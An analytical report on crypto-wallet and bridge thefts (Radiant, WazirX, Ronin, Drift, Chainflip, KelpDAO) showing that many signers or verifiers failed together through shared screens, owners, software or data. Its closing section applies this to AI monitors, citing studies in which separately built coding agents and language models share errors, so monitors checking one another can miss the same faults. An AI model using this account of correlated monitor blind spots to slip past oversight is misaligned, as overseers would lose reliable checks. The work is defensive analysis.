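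The signers at Radiant Capital, a platform for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, used hardware wallets and lived in different places. According to the company's first post-mortem, this made a coordinated physical attack less likely. But attackers had infected the devices of at least three core developers, according to the post-mortem as quoted in The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*.

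The infection came from a single Telegram message, sent on 11 September by someone posing as a former contractor, with a zipped PDF attached. SecurityWeek reports that the developer who received it forwarded it to colleagues for feedback, which infected several computers. Each infected machine then displayed a legitimate transaction while sending a malicious one to the hardware wallet. Unlike Bybit's signers, who shared a web page, Radiant's signers used separate machines, but working at a distance from one another did not protect them because they trusted one another's files.

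The large pool of signers also helped the attackers. Halborn, a blockchain security firm, notes that the eleven potential signers gave them many targets. Any of 165 groups of three could approve a transaction, compared with 20 in a 3-of-6 wallet. If each signer has the same small, independent chance of being compromised, attackers are about eight times as likely to compromise three signers in the larger pool.

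Radiant's team had done more than look at the screen. According to the company's follow-up report, written after an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the team simulated transactions in Tenderly, a service that predicts what a transaction will do, and verified the underlying data. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital* quotes the company's conclusion that these checks "showed no obvious discrepancies".

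The team probably checked the wrong transaction. A simulator predicts the result of only the transaction it is given. If the signers gave it the one on their screens, it correctly predicted a harmless result, while the malware sent something else to the hardware wallets. This could have happened even if Tenderly's own servers were secure. Simulating the displayed transaction again would have reassured the signers without making them any safer. The data check would have failed in the same way if the team did it on the infected computers.

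Radiant mentioned minor glitches and error messages during the attack, but Halborn explains that occasional failures are normal when people sign such transactions. Each failure looked like an ordinary fault, so the attackers could collect signatures over several attempts.

Radiant put the loss at $50 million, and other estimates went up to $58 million. Hacken's *Radiant's Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* counts $48 million lost in the main attack and another $5 million to $6 million taken from users who had given the platform open-ended permission to move their tokens.

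Sources also disagree about the cause. After the Bybit theft, Cyfrin wrote that people now believed the weak point in all these attacks was Safe's interface rather than the users' machines. That is hard to accept in Radiant's case, because its investigation with Mandiant identified the malware, the file that carried it and the date it arrived.

### WazirX

WazirX, an Indian exchange, kept funds in a Safe contract but operated it through an interface from Liminal, a custody company. WazirX employees held five of the six keys and Liminal held the sixth. A payment normally needed three WazirX approvals and then Liminal's, according to WazirX's preliminary report, which PYMNTS quotes. Attackers stole $234.9 million, or 45% of the exchange's user funds.

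Both companies say that the employees signed something other than what they saw. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* blames three infected computers at WazirX and gives this sequence:

1. One employee tried to send a token payment. Liminal's system received a signature that did not match the transaction it had prepared, and rejected it.
2. A second employee tried the payment again, with the same result.
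3. A third employee tried to approve a different payment and also signed the malicious transaction. Liminal's key added its signature to the payment, which then failed on the blockchain because the third employee's signature did not fit.
4. The attackers now had three usable signatures. They submitted the malicious transaction, and Liminal's key supplied the fourth.

If this account is right, WazirX had the check that Safe's service seems to have lacked, and the check worked twice. It did not prevent the theft, because rejecting a transaction does not cancel the signature on it, and the attackers could keep each signature and use it later. The two rejections could have served as a warning, but the employees saw only an error saying that the transaction had failed.

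WazirX instead says that the mismatch arose in Liminal's interface and that someone had replaced the contents of the transaction. According to Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist*, it also says that Liminal's safeguards should have blocked the malicious transaction because it went to an address outside the list of approved destinations. Liminal replies that the attackers had filled the fields its policy check examined with legitimate details. The two companies thus agree that the last check let the transaction through, whichever of them caused the swap.

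Liminal's signature was also less independent than the 4-of-6 rule suggests. The company explains that its key signs once the required number of valid client signatures has arrived. After three employees had signed, only the automated policy check could have blocked the fourth signature, and that check passed.

WazirX and Liminal have each published a forensic finding that clears their own equipment, but neither finding shows where the swap took place. In August 2024 WazirX announced that Mandiant had found no evidence of compromise on the three laptops used for signing. WazirX took this to mean that the attack had largely originated at Liminal, according to Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX's Systems & Laptops Not Compromised*. Liminal had at first considered that the breach could have been at its client or in its own interface. It then hired the auditor Grant Thornton, which, by Liminal's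 account, found Liminal's systems clean. Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analytics firm, wrote after Mandiant's finding that nobody knew how the attackers had got past four signatories.

Liminal's *WazirX Incident Update* argues that the Radiant theft followed exactly the same method as the WazirX theft, with rejected transactions, mismatched signatures and a final change of control. The similarities are real, and at Radiant the fault lay in the signers' computers. But Liminal has an obvious interest in the comparison, and in the later Bybit theft the same kind of false display came through a provider's web code, with no sign of a breach at Bybit itself. The resemblance therefore cannot show which company's systems failed in the WazirX theft.

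### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key on a particular message. The blockchain verified this correctly in all three thefts. But a multisig wallet treats the signature as evidence that a person looked at a payment and agreed to it. That holds only if the signed message matches what the person saw, which the wallet's contract cannot check.

Stronger key protection does not stop a false screen from deceiving signers. Zhou told Fortune that Bybit now guards its keys with tamper-resistant hardware and that only a physical break-in would let anyone touch the tokens. That is a sensible defence against key theft, but the attackers in February 2025 did not steal the keys.

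A higher threshold would not have fixed this either. Had Bybit required all six owners to sign, the attackers would have needed three more people to trust the same page. However many people sign, the number of independent reviews depends on how many separate sources of information they have. The page was the only source that Bybit's three signers could read. When Zhou opened the transaction, two colleagues had already signed, but their signatures were no evidence that the page was genuine, because they had relied on it too.

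## Several signatures from one organisation or one deception

Bybit's three signers were separate people, though they all relied on one web page. Other multi-party systems have more keys than decision-makers. If one company holds three of a wallet's five keys, a 3-of-5 rule requires only that company's consent, and an attacker who breaks into the company may get all three signatures. The blockchain records which keys signed a transaction but not who controls them, so outsiders can easily overestimate the protection.

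A better measure is the smallest number of separate people or organisations an attacker must take over or deceive to get enough approvals, which is one for the wallet in this example.

### Ronin

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Nine computers, called validators, confirmed Ronin's transactions, and each had its own key. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a bridge, whose contract held their deposits and paid out a withdrawal once five of the nine validators had signed it.

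On 23 March 2022 attackers forged two withdrawals from the Ronin Network bridge and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the total at roughly $625 million.

Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, traces the theft to a single Sky Mavis employee, whom the attackers compromised through spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their target). The attackers used that employee's access to enter Sky Mavis's systems and gain control of its four validators, which left them one signature short of the number they needed.

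The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attackers, who were already inside Sky Mavis's systems, used it to get Axie DAO's signature.

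Ronin describes all five private keys as hacked, but its account of the fifth suggests that the attackers needed only a signature, which they could get without copying the key. Axie DAO could have stored its key securely and still lost control over what the key signed.

To see the effect of the permission, suppose that Sky Mavis ran four validators, five other organisations ran one each, and each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised.

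| Who controls the nine keys | Yearly chance of losing five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 1 in 80 million |
| One organisation with four keys, five with one each | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, but the largest can also sign for one of the others | 1 in 100 |

The rule is 5-of-9 in every row. In the last row, the bridge is no safer than Sky Mavis alone.

A week after the theft, Sky Mavis updated Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) to name the small number of validators as the root cause. This explanation is only partly convincing. More validators would have helped if other organisations had run them and the threshold had also risen, but extra validators on Sky Mavis's own systems would have given the attackers more signatures. The company had increased the number to 11 by the time of its post-mortem and set a long-term goal of more than 100.

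It also raised the threshold from five to eight. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, and a higher threshold would presumably have delayed withdrawals when they did. With the same assumed numbers and the permission still in place, an 8-of-9 rule cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 25 million, because the attackers would need signatures from three more organisations.

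Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and it discovered the loss only after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Axie DAO's validator had signed both withdrawals, apparently without anyone there noticing either.

### Drift

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could approve a change to its settings. On 1 April 2026 attackers used two members' approvals to make themselves the exchange's administrator. Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), while BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) calculates $285.3 million from the account that received the withdrawals.

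Unlike the Ronin validators, the two signers were separate people using their own keys, but the same campaign targeted both. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes how the attackers posed as a quantitative trading firm, began building relationships with Drift's staff in person in fall 2025, and went to major industry conferences over the following months. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* adds that they stayed in contact over Telegram, staged technical integrations, and used malicious tools and apps to get into contributors' devices.

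Drift later blamed a North Korean group, UNC4736, which Mandiant had already linked to the Radiant Capital theft. Soon after the attack, the research firm Four Pillars was more cautious because the attackers had laundered the money through somewhat different routes than in earlier North Korean thefts.

BlockSec reconstructs the final stage from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

- **23 March.** Four special accounts appeared on Solana that allow a signed transaction to stay valid indefinitely. The attackers controlled two of them, and the other two were linked to members of the Security Council, which indicates that two members had already signed something.
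- **27 March.** Drift reorganised the council because of a planned change in membership. This cancelled the signatures that the attackers had collected.
- **30 March.** Another such account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. By BlockSec's reading, the attackers again had two approvals.
- **1 April.** Drift made a routine test withdrawal. About a minute later, the attackers submitted two transactions that council members had signed in advance. The first created a proposal to hand over control and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the proposal.

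The attackers then had Drift accept as collateral a nearly worthless token they had created. They valued it using a price feed they controlled, raised the exchange's withdrawal limits and removed real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Auditors had reviewed Drift's code several times since 2022, and Four Pillars points out that the code worked exactly as they had verified. The audits did not cover how the council managed its powers.

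BlockSec and Four Pillars both think the attackers misrepresented the transactions to the signers, probably as routine administration. BlockSec suggests that the reorganisation made this easier, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during one.

The reorganisation may have helped the attackers in another way. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* reports that it replaced four of the five members and lowered the threshold from three signatures to two, although BlockSec treats two as already sufficient on 23 March. If Rekt's account is right, the attackers' first two signatures were one short, and the reorganisation cancelled them but also removed the need for a third. In the earlier phishing example, lowering the threshold from three to two would raise the attackers' chance of success from 16% to 47%.

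### Approvals that do not expire

An ordinary Solana transaction includes a code from a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that code is about a minute old. The durable nonce accounts used in the Drift theft replace this code with a stored value, and the signed transaction stays valid until someone updates that value. BlockSec notes that a signer cannot withdraw the signature unless whoever has authority over the account updates the value.

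The feature has ordinary uses, such as signing on a computer that is kept offline, but it also lets an attacker collect approvals one at a time. If approvals expired, the attacker would have to deceive enough people within the same short period, rather than keeping each approval while trying to deceive the others.

Suppose attackers send bad requests to five signers for 30 days, and each signer has an independent 2% chance per day of approving one. The table compares approvals that expire at the end of each day with approvals that remain valid for all 30 days.

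| Rule | Chance of success if approvals expire daily | Chance of success if they do not expire |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 11% | 75% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.2% | 42% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 in 10 million | 2% |

Expiry matters more at higher thresholds, because the attacker has to deceive more signers on the same day. Its benefit depends on the signers making their mistakes at different times. One convincing message that fools everybody on the same morning would defeat a daily expiry rule.

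Lasting approvals also help an attacker stay hidden. If Drift's signers had used ordinary transactions, the attackers would have had to submit the first approval within about a minute. A proposal to hand over the exchange, with one approval on it, would then have been visible on the public blockchain while they were still looking for the second. Instead, they held both approvals and chose when to submit them. According to Liminal, the WazirX attackers also kept signatures from rejected transactions until they had enough.

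Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* says the attackers had the malicious transactions signed months in advance. This conflicts with BlockSec's timeline, in which the reorganisation cancelled every signature from before 27 March. On that timeline, the two signatures the attackers used were at most five days old. A one-week expiry on approvals would not have stopped them, but a limit of a few hours might have. Replacing the signers or their keys also cancels existing approvals, but it does not limit how long later ones remain valid.

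Many multisig systems also have a timelock, a compulsory delay between the final approval and execution. Drift had set its delay to zero, so the takeover was complete as soon as the second approval arrived. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for changes of this kind, which would have given the other three council members two days to see that someone was replacing the administrator. Unlike expiry, a delay can work even if the attackers deceive enough signers at once, but only if somebody is watching. At Ronin, where the loss went unnoticed for six days, a 48-hour delay would probably have run out before anyone looked.

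### Chainflip

Chainflip is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies across blockchains. On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, almost everything they held. The network had one of the highest signing thresholds of any system of this kind. Chainflip's *System Overview* describes vaults controlled by up to 150 validators, 100 of which must take part in each signature.

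Chainflip's *FROST Signature Scheme* explains that each validator holds a share of a single key, much as in Shamir's scheme, and that two-thirds of the validators together can produce one valid signature instead of 100 separate ones. No computer assembles the whole key. The validators' software signs automatically, so the threshold protects against the capture of machines but does not mean that 100 people have reviewed a payment.

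On the day of the theft, Molly White, who tracks cryptocurrency failures, wrote that it was unclear how anyone could have obtained the key, since each validator held only part of it and the network replaced it every three days. Two days later, Chainflip published an explanation in its *Incident Report* (2026), but cautioned that some steps were not yet fully confirmed.

According to the company, the attacker registered as a new validator by depositing the minimum stake, 20,500 of the network's own tokens. The account never became one of the validators that control the vaults. But existing validators have to communicate with a newcomer before it can join, so they began accepting connections from the account seven minutes after it registered. The attacker used these connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library, third-party code that the validator software relied on. The flaw let the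 attacker run programs on validators' machines and copy their key shares. With enough shares, the attacker could sign withdrawals that the network had never requested. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the connections opened.

If this account is correct, the shared cause was software. All of the validators run Chainflip's program, and Chainflip's *Validators* warns operators that they may lose part of their deposit if they don't keep it up to date. This requirement is reasonable because the validators must agree with one another and outdated software is often insecure. But it also means that a flaw in the current version is likely to be on most of the machines. An attacker who has found a way into one can use the same method on the next, as Schneider warned about replicated systems.

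An earlier Chainflip article had argued that an attack would cost more than it could earn, assuming the attacker would have to corrupt a threshold of validators at the same time. That estimate is reasonable for bribing 100 operators or buying 100 places in the network, but not for exploiting a software flaw, which takes about as much work to find whether it opens one machine or all of them. The cryptography depends on a similar assumption. IETF's *FROST* (2022), a draft standard for the signature scheme, notes that threshold schemes generally assume an attacker controls fewer participants than the threshold, and the scheme's security guarantees no longer apply once an attacker reaches it.

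Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* argues that the theft required only extracting a threshold number of key shares from machines the attacker could reach, not compromising that many validators. The distinction seems thin, because a validator is effectively compromised once an attacker has copied its share. The high threshold still required the attacker to enter many machines, but because they shared a flaw, each additional one took little extra effort.

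Chainflip also had fewer operators than validators. Chainflip's *Proposal 008 Passed* (2026) shows that when the network voted on a compensation plan in September 2026, one operator ran 14 of the 128 validators and another ran four. The network counted votes by validator, so the larger operator removed 14 votes by abstaining. Anyone can win places in the network by outbidding others, and nothing in Chainflip's description limits an operator to one. This concentration does not seem to have played a part in the theft. But with 128 validators, a two-thirds threshold would have been about 85 rather than 100, so an attacker who entered the larger operator's systems might have obtained about a sixth of the required shares.

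As at Ronin, some authority remained in place after it was no longer needed. Chainflip activated new keys at 08:21, about 100 minutes after the first theft. Three hours later the attacker used the old key to take another 10.48 bitcoin, according to Onchain Diary. This was probably possible because new keys do not protect bitcoin still in the old wallet, and the old key works until the network moves those coins.

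An automated monitor posted an alert eight minutes after the first theft and 22 minutes before the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault. The company was still testing the monitor, which had produced false alarms, and had not connected it to the system that calls staff. A team member raised the alarm at 07:41, an hour after the first theft and about 30 minutes after the attacker had emptied the vault.

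A similar network, THORChain, had lost about $10.7 million from one of its five vaults in May 2026. According to THORChain, the attacker was a single validator operator who had joined two days earlier. The network had more than 100 participants (Peterson, 2026, *One bad node*), but one was able to steal from a vault by combining three minor flaws in the code that validators used to sign together, according to THORChain's second report. Chains that THORChain secured with a different signature scheme were never exposed. Chainflip had chosen FROST over THORChain's scheme, mainly because FROST works with larger groups. That choice avoided THORChain's flaws but not the flaw in Chainflip's networking library, because validators with different cryptography can still share other code.

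### What the approvers had in common

In each theft, a small number of failures produced all the approvals that the rule required.

| | Ronin | Drift | Chainflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals required | 5 of 9 | 2 of 5 | Two-thirds of up to 150 |
| What the approvers shared | An owner, plus a leftover permission | Exposure to one campaign of deception | Software, according to the company's investigation |
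| How the attackers got the approvals | They compromised one employee | They misled two council members | They exploited one flaw on many machines |
| What a higher threshold would have required | Breaking into other organisations | Deceiving more council members | Repeating the same attack on more machines |

The last row shows why the number of keys is a poor guide to security. At Ronin, the sixth signature would have been much harder to get than the first five, because it belonged to someone outside the attackers' reach. At Drift, a third signature would have needed another successful deception. That was perhaps not a large obstacle for attackers who had spent months getting to know the staff and who recovered within three days after losing their first signatures. At Chainflip, the last share was probably about as easy to copy as the first.

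Separating the approvers by employer would have helped most at Ronin. Chainflip's validators already had different operators, who didn't need to trust or even know one another, but they still ran the same vulnerable code. At Drift, members from unrelated companies might have been harder to befriend through the same conferences and business contacts, but the attackers could still have approached each company in turn, especially while the approvals they had already collected stayed valid.

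## Verifiers fed by the same data

Chainflip's validators failed after an attacker got into their machines. An automated approver can also approve a theft because the data it reads is false, even when its keys are safe and its software works as designed. On 18 April 2026, attackers used false data to take 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO's bridge.

### How the bridge checked a transfer

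rsETH is a tradable token that represents ether its owners have locked up to earn rewards. KelpDAO kept a store of rsETH in a contract on Ethereum, while matching tokens circulated on other blockchains. When someone gave up tokens on another chain, the contract released the same number on Ethereum. This arrangement is a cross-chain bridge, like Ronin's.

Ethereum has no built-in way to check what happens on another blockchain, so the bridge relied on a verifier, a service that monitors the other chain and signs a statement once a transfer there is final. LayerZero Labs, which developed the messaging system the bridge used, ran this verifier. It got its information from RPC (remote procedure call) nodes, servers that provide data about a blockchain, such as whether a particular transfer has happened.

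LayerZero calls such a service a decentralized verifier network. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), this one was itself a multisig committee. Its servers read the other chain and signed what they found, and a contract on Ethereum checked that enough registered keys had signed. But LayerZero held all the keys and ran all the servers, which relied on the same data nodes. A higher threshold within the committee would have made little difference, because each extra server would have read from the same nodes.

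### The attack on the data

On 6 March attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code that gave them access to the developer's computer. There they collected session keys, the codes that keep a user logged in, which they used from 30 March to explore the company's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April they altered the running software of two of LayerZero's internal RPC nodes.

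LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, describes the two nodes as independent because they ran on separate clusters of machines with no direct connection. The clusters were also in different regions. That separation would have helped in a power cut, but one developer's access was enough to reach both clusters.

The verifier also queried an outside provider, which the attackers had not compromised. They flooded it with traffic until it stopped responding, and LayerZero's system fell back on the two poisoned nodes. Those nodes reported that someone had sent 116,500 rsETH from a blockchain called Unichain. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* points out that no such transaction existed. The verifier's servers signed anyway, the contract on Ethereum accepted the signatures, and the bridge released the tokens. The attackers deposited most of them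 with Aave, a lending platform, and borrowed about $190 million against them.

Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had copied the signing keys. The rule that makes the verifier wait until a transfer is final was still in force, but it had no effect because the poisoned nodes also supplied the evidence of finality. Radiant's transaction simulations probably failed for the same reason.

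### How a fallback removes independence

A fallback rule keeps a service running when one of its sources stops responding. This works well when the failure is accidental, because the remaining sources are usually accurate. During an attack, however, the rule can exclude the one source that would have revealed the false data.

LayerZero says that poisoning the two internal nodes was not enough to forge a message while the outside provider was available. Because the verifier could fall back on the internal nodes, the attackers only had to make that provider unavailable instead of corrupting it too. This is usually easier, since flooding a server with traffic does not require breaking into it.

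Suppose attackers have a 1% chance per year of poisoning a verifier's internal nodes and, independently, a 1% chance of poisoning its outside provider. They also have a 50% chance of knocking the provider offline when they try. If the verifier signs only when data from both sources match, the attackers succeed about once in 10,000 years. If it falls back on the internal nodes whenever the provider is offline, they succeed about once in 200 years.

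Accidental outages seldom coincide with a break-in, but attackers can cause an outage once they have poisoned the other nodes. Routine tests are unlikely to reveal this weakness. An engineer who disconnects the outside provider to test the fallback will see the internal nodes take over and return correct answers, because nobody has poisoned them.

The verifier could instead have stopped signing when it lost its outside source. Anyone able to flood the provider could then have halted the bridge, much as one broken approver can hold up harmless work when every approver has a veto. But a delay of a few hours would have been worth accepting for a transfer of $292 million.

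The outage was also a warning. According to LayerZero's incident report, the flood began 65 minutes before the theft, but the times in its first statement imply only 15 minutes. A person might have struggled to respond in 15 minutes, but an automatic rule could have suspended signing immediately.

LayerZero now requires agreement among several data sources, with different providers, hosting environments and locations. Such a rule protects the verifier only if the required number stays the same during an outage. Suppose a verifier reads five nodes and attackers have poisoned two. If it always needs three matching answers, the two poisoned nodes cannot mislead it. But if it accepts a majority of the nodes that respond, the attackers can knock two of the three honest nodes offline and outvote the third.

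### Monitoring that received different answers

LayerZero had tools that monitored its RPC nodes, but the poisoned nodes sent forged data only to the verifier. They returned correct data to every other computer that queried them, including those tools and the company's Scan service, which supplied information to its internal monitoring.

The nodes sent forged data about Unichain only to the verifier, which hid the attack better than sending it to everyone would have. If everyone had received the forged data, a monitor comparing the nodes with outside sources could have noticed the difference. Instead, the monitoring tools received data that matched the outside sources, so their checks gave no evidence of what the nodes were sending the verifier.

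To catch this, a monitor has to compare the data the verifier used with data from another source. LayerZero is developing such a check, which would raise an alert when the verifier's view of a blockchain differs from that of other observers. A monitor could also have started from the release of tokens on Ethereum, which was public, and searched for the matching transfer on Unichain through an honest node. It would have found none. That would have come too late to stop the first theft, but it might have helped with what followed.

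*Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, by yyctrader, reports that the verifier signed two more forged messages, worth over $100 million in total, before KelpDAO paused its contracts and blocked the messages. KelpDAO also says it had to tell LayerZero about the attack.

### One verifier instead of two

The bridge had a 1-of-1 rule, so LayerZero's verifier alone could authorise a release. The theft is therefore evidence about the inner layer, where a committee of signing servers and a set of data nodes failed together. It does not show two separately run verifiers failing together.

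According to LayerZero, the bridge required two verifiers until KelpDAO changed the setting to one. The account that could change this setting was an ordinary blockchain account controlled by one key, so removing a verifier did not require several approvals. LayerZero now recommends a multisig wallet for such changes.

The two companies disagreed about who was to blame for the setting. KelpDAO's *Incident Response · April 19, 2026* (2026) attributes the breach to third-party infrastructure. LayerZero said the same day that the theft was a direct consequence of KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier, and that this choice went against LayerZero's consistent advice. In May KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's staff had reviewed its settings over two and a half years without warning that a single verifier was a serious risk.

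KelpDAO published a screenshot in which a LayerZero employee apparently had "no problem" with KelpDAO using the default settings. CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot, but found that LayerZero's quick-start guide and an example configuration listed LayerZero's verifier as the only one required (*Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million*, 2026). LayerZero replied that almost all of its defaults used several verifiers, and that single-verifier templates pointed to a dummy verifier that rejects every message until the developer chooses real ones. The blockchain researcher Banteg could not prove which setting KelpDAO had first deployed, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO claims LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million*.

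KelpDAO's single-verifier setting was common. About 47% of the 2,665 active applications on LayerZero used one verifier, 45% used two, and about 5% used three or more. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had previously audited LayerZero, said that he had reported the same attack pattern and that LayerZero had rejected his report because an attack would require deceiving all the verifiers, although nearly half of the applications had only one.

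LayerZero could also have refused to act as anyone's only verifier. On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communication and admitted that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier serve alone for high-value transactions. It had not policed what the verifier was protecting. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) calls this a significant concession, given that LayerZero had at first blamed KelpDAO.

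LayerZero's verifier now checks each application's settings and does not sign if it is the only verifier required. The company is also raising its default to five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. KelpDAO nevertheless moved its token to a competing system run by Chainlink.

### Whether a second verifier would have helped

OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security firm, argues that requiring two independent verifiers would have made the attack ineffective. LayerZero agrees, saying the attackers would have had to compromise both at once. These arguments hold only if the verifiers are independent. The table below is based on a hypothetical case in which KelpDAO required two verifiers and the attackers used the same method.

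| Where the second verifier gets its data | Likely result |
|---|---|
| LayerZero's internal nodes | The attackers send it the same forged answer, and both verifiers sign |
| Only the outside provider that the attackers flooded | It receives no answer and cannot sign, so the money stays put but transfers stop |
| The flooded provider, with its own honest nodes as a fallback | It finds no such transfer and refuses to sign |
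| A separate provider that stays online | It finds no such transfer and refuses to sign |

A second verifier would probably have stopped this theft, because the poisoned nodes were internal to LayerZero and another company would have been unlikely to use them. But the attackers had six weeks between infecting the developer's computer and taking the money, and they might have used some of that time to look for a way into the second company.

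Digital Money Box's *Crypto Community Slams LayerZero* reports a more pessimistic view from an analyst called The Smart Ape, who claims that all verifiers read from the same few RPC providers, mostly hosted by Amazon or Google. If so, poisoning one popular provider could deceive several verifiers at once, and requiring five of them would add little. This is a good objection to relying on the number of verifiers, but it doesn't fit the April attack very well, because the attackers poisoned LayerZero's own nodes and had to stop the outside provider from responding.

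Sharing a cloud company is less dangerous than sharing a data provider. An intruder who gets into one customer's cloud account doesn't automatically get into another's, although an outage at the cloud company could affect both. Ankr, which sells verifier services, warns against second verifiers that share a cloud company or a data provider with the first.

KelpDAO also alleged a link between LayerZero's verifier and one run by a company called Nethermind. It listed 15 addresses that it said had administrator rights over both. CoinDesk has not verified the claim. Even if it is true, administrators cannot forge approvals or change the list of signers, according to LayerZero's report, though they can delay messages and withdraw fees. Shared administrators could therefore stop two verifiers at once, whereas shared data nodes could make both approve a theft.

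Other operators had to judge how closely their systems resembled the one that had failed. Brale's *Containing our LayerZero DVN in response to the KelpDAO incident* explains that the company took its verifier offline because it matched "the shape" of LayerZero's. Brale expected no interruption for customers who used other verifiers.

A bridge can instead require approval through routes that differ in more than who operates them. ChainSecurity's *Sky LayerZero Governance DVN* describes a system for the cryptocurrency project Sky that checks each message through Chainlink, a multisig wallet that Sky controls, and a group of verifiers aligned with LayerZero. Any two of the three must agree. Deceiving LayerZero's verifiers would not be enough to pass a forged message, but if two of the routes read the other blockchain through the same provider, an attacker who poisoned that provider's data could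 still obtain both approvals.

Some checks work without reading the other blockchain. Hypernative (2026), a security company, calculated that the forged transfer was 327 times larger than any the bridge had previously received. It took 74% of the stored tokens, and the bridge had no limit on transfer size or daily volume to stop it. The amount was written in the message, so poisoned nodes could not have hidden it from a contract that enforced a limit. A daily limit of ten times the previous largest transfer would have capped the day's loss at about $9 million, even with every verifier deceived.

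## How far separately built AI monitors share errors

LayerZero's verifier signed a false message because its data was false. Approvers with accurate data can still share blind spots. Developers who use a second AI model to check the first hope that the two have different blind spots, especially if different companies built them. Software engineers once hoped the same about programs written by separate teams.

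### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to read radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

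The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect only about 126 tests with shared failures.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

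About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They didn't blame the specification, which people had already used and corrected in an earlier experiment. When asked which parts had caused them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others.

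The experiment showed only that voting among programs may be less reliable than we would predict if we assumed the programs fail independently, not that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI coding agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and had each combination write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

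That comparison probably understates the dependence. One program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, when about five would be expected if they failed independently.

Programs written by agents from different companies still shared errors. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 came from different agents. The main shared fault was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

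Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle fault comes from a hard part, since the question has one correct answer and the agents took the same wrong shortcut. The paper identifies ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, where the specification leaves open how to measure an angle. Clearer wording would help with those two but might not prevent the circle fault.

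Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The worst group of three failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of its members shared a fault and outvoted the third. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the block of inputs that triggers this fault, so about 31% of the groups had a faulty majority. Under 3-of-3 approval, where any one program can block the decision, only the 5% of groups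 in which all three programs shared the fault would have failed on the whole block.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, researchers can check whether they chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

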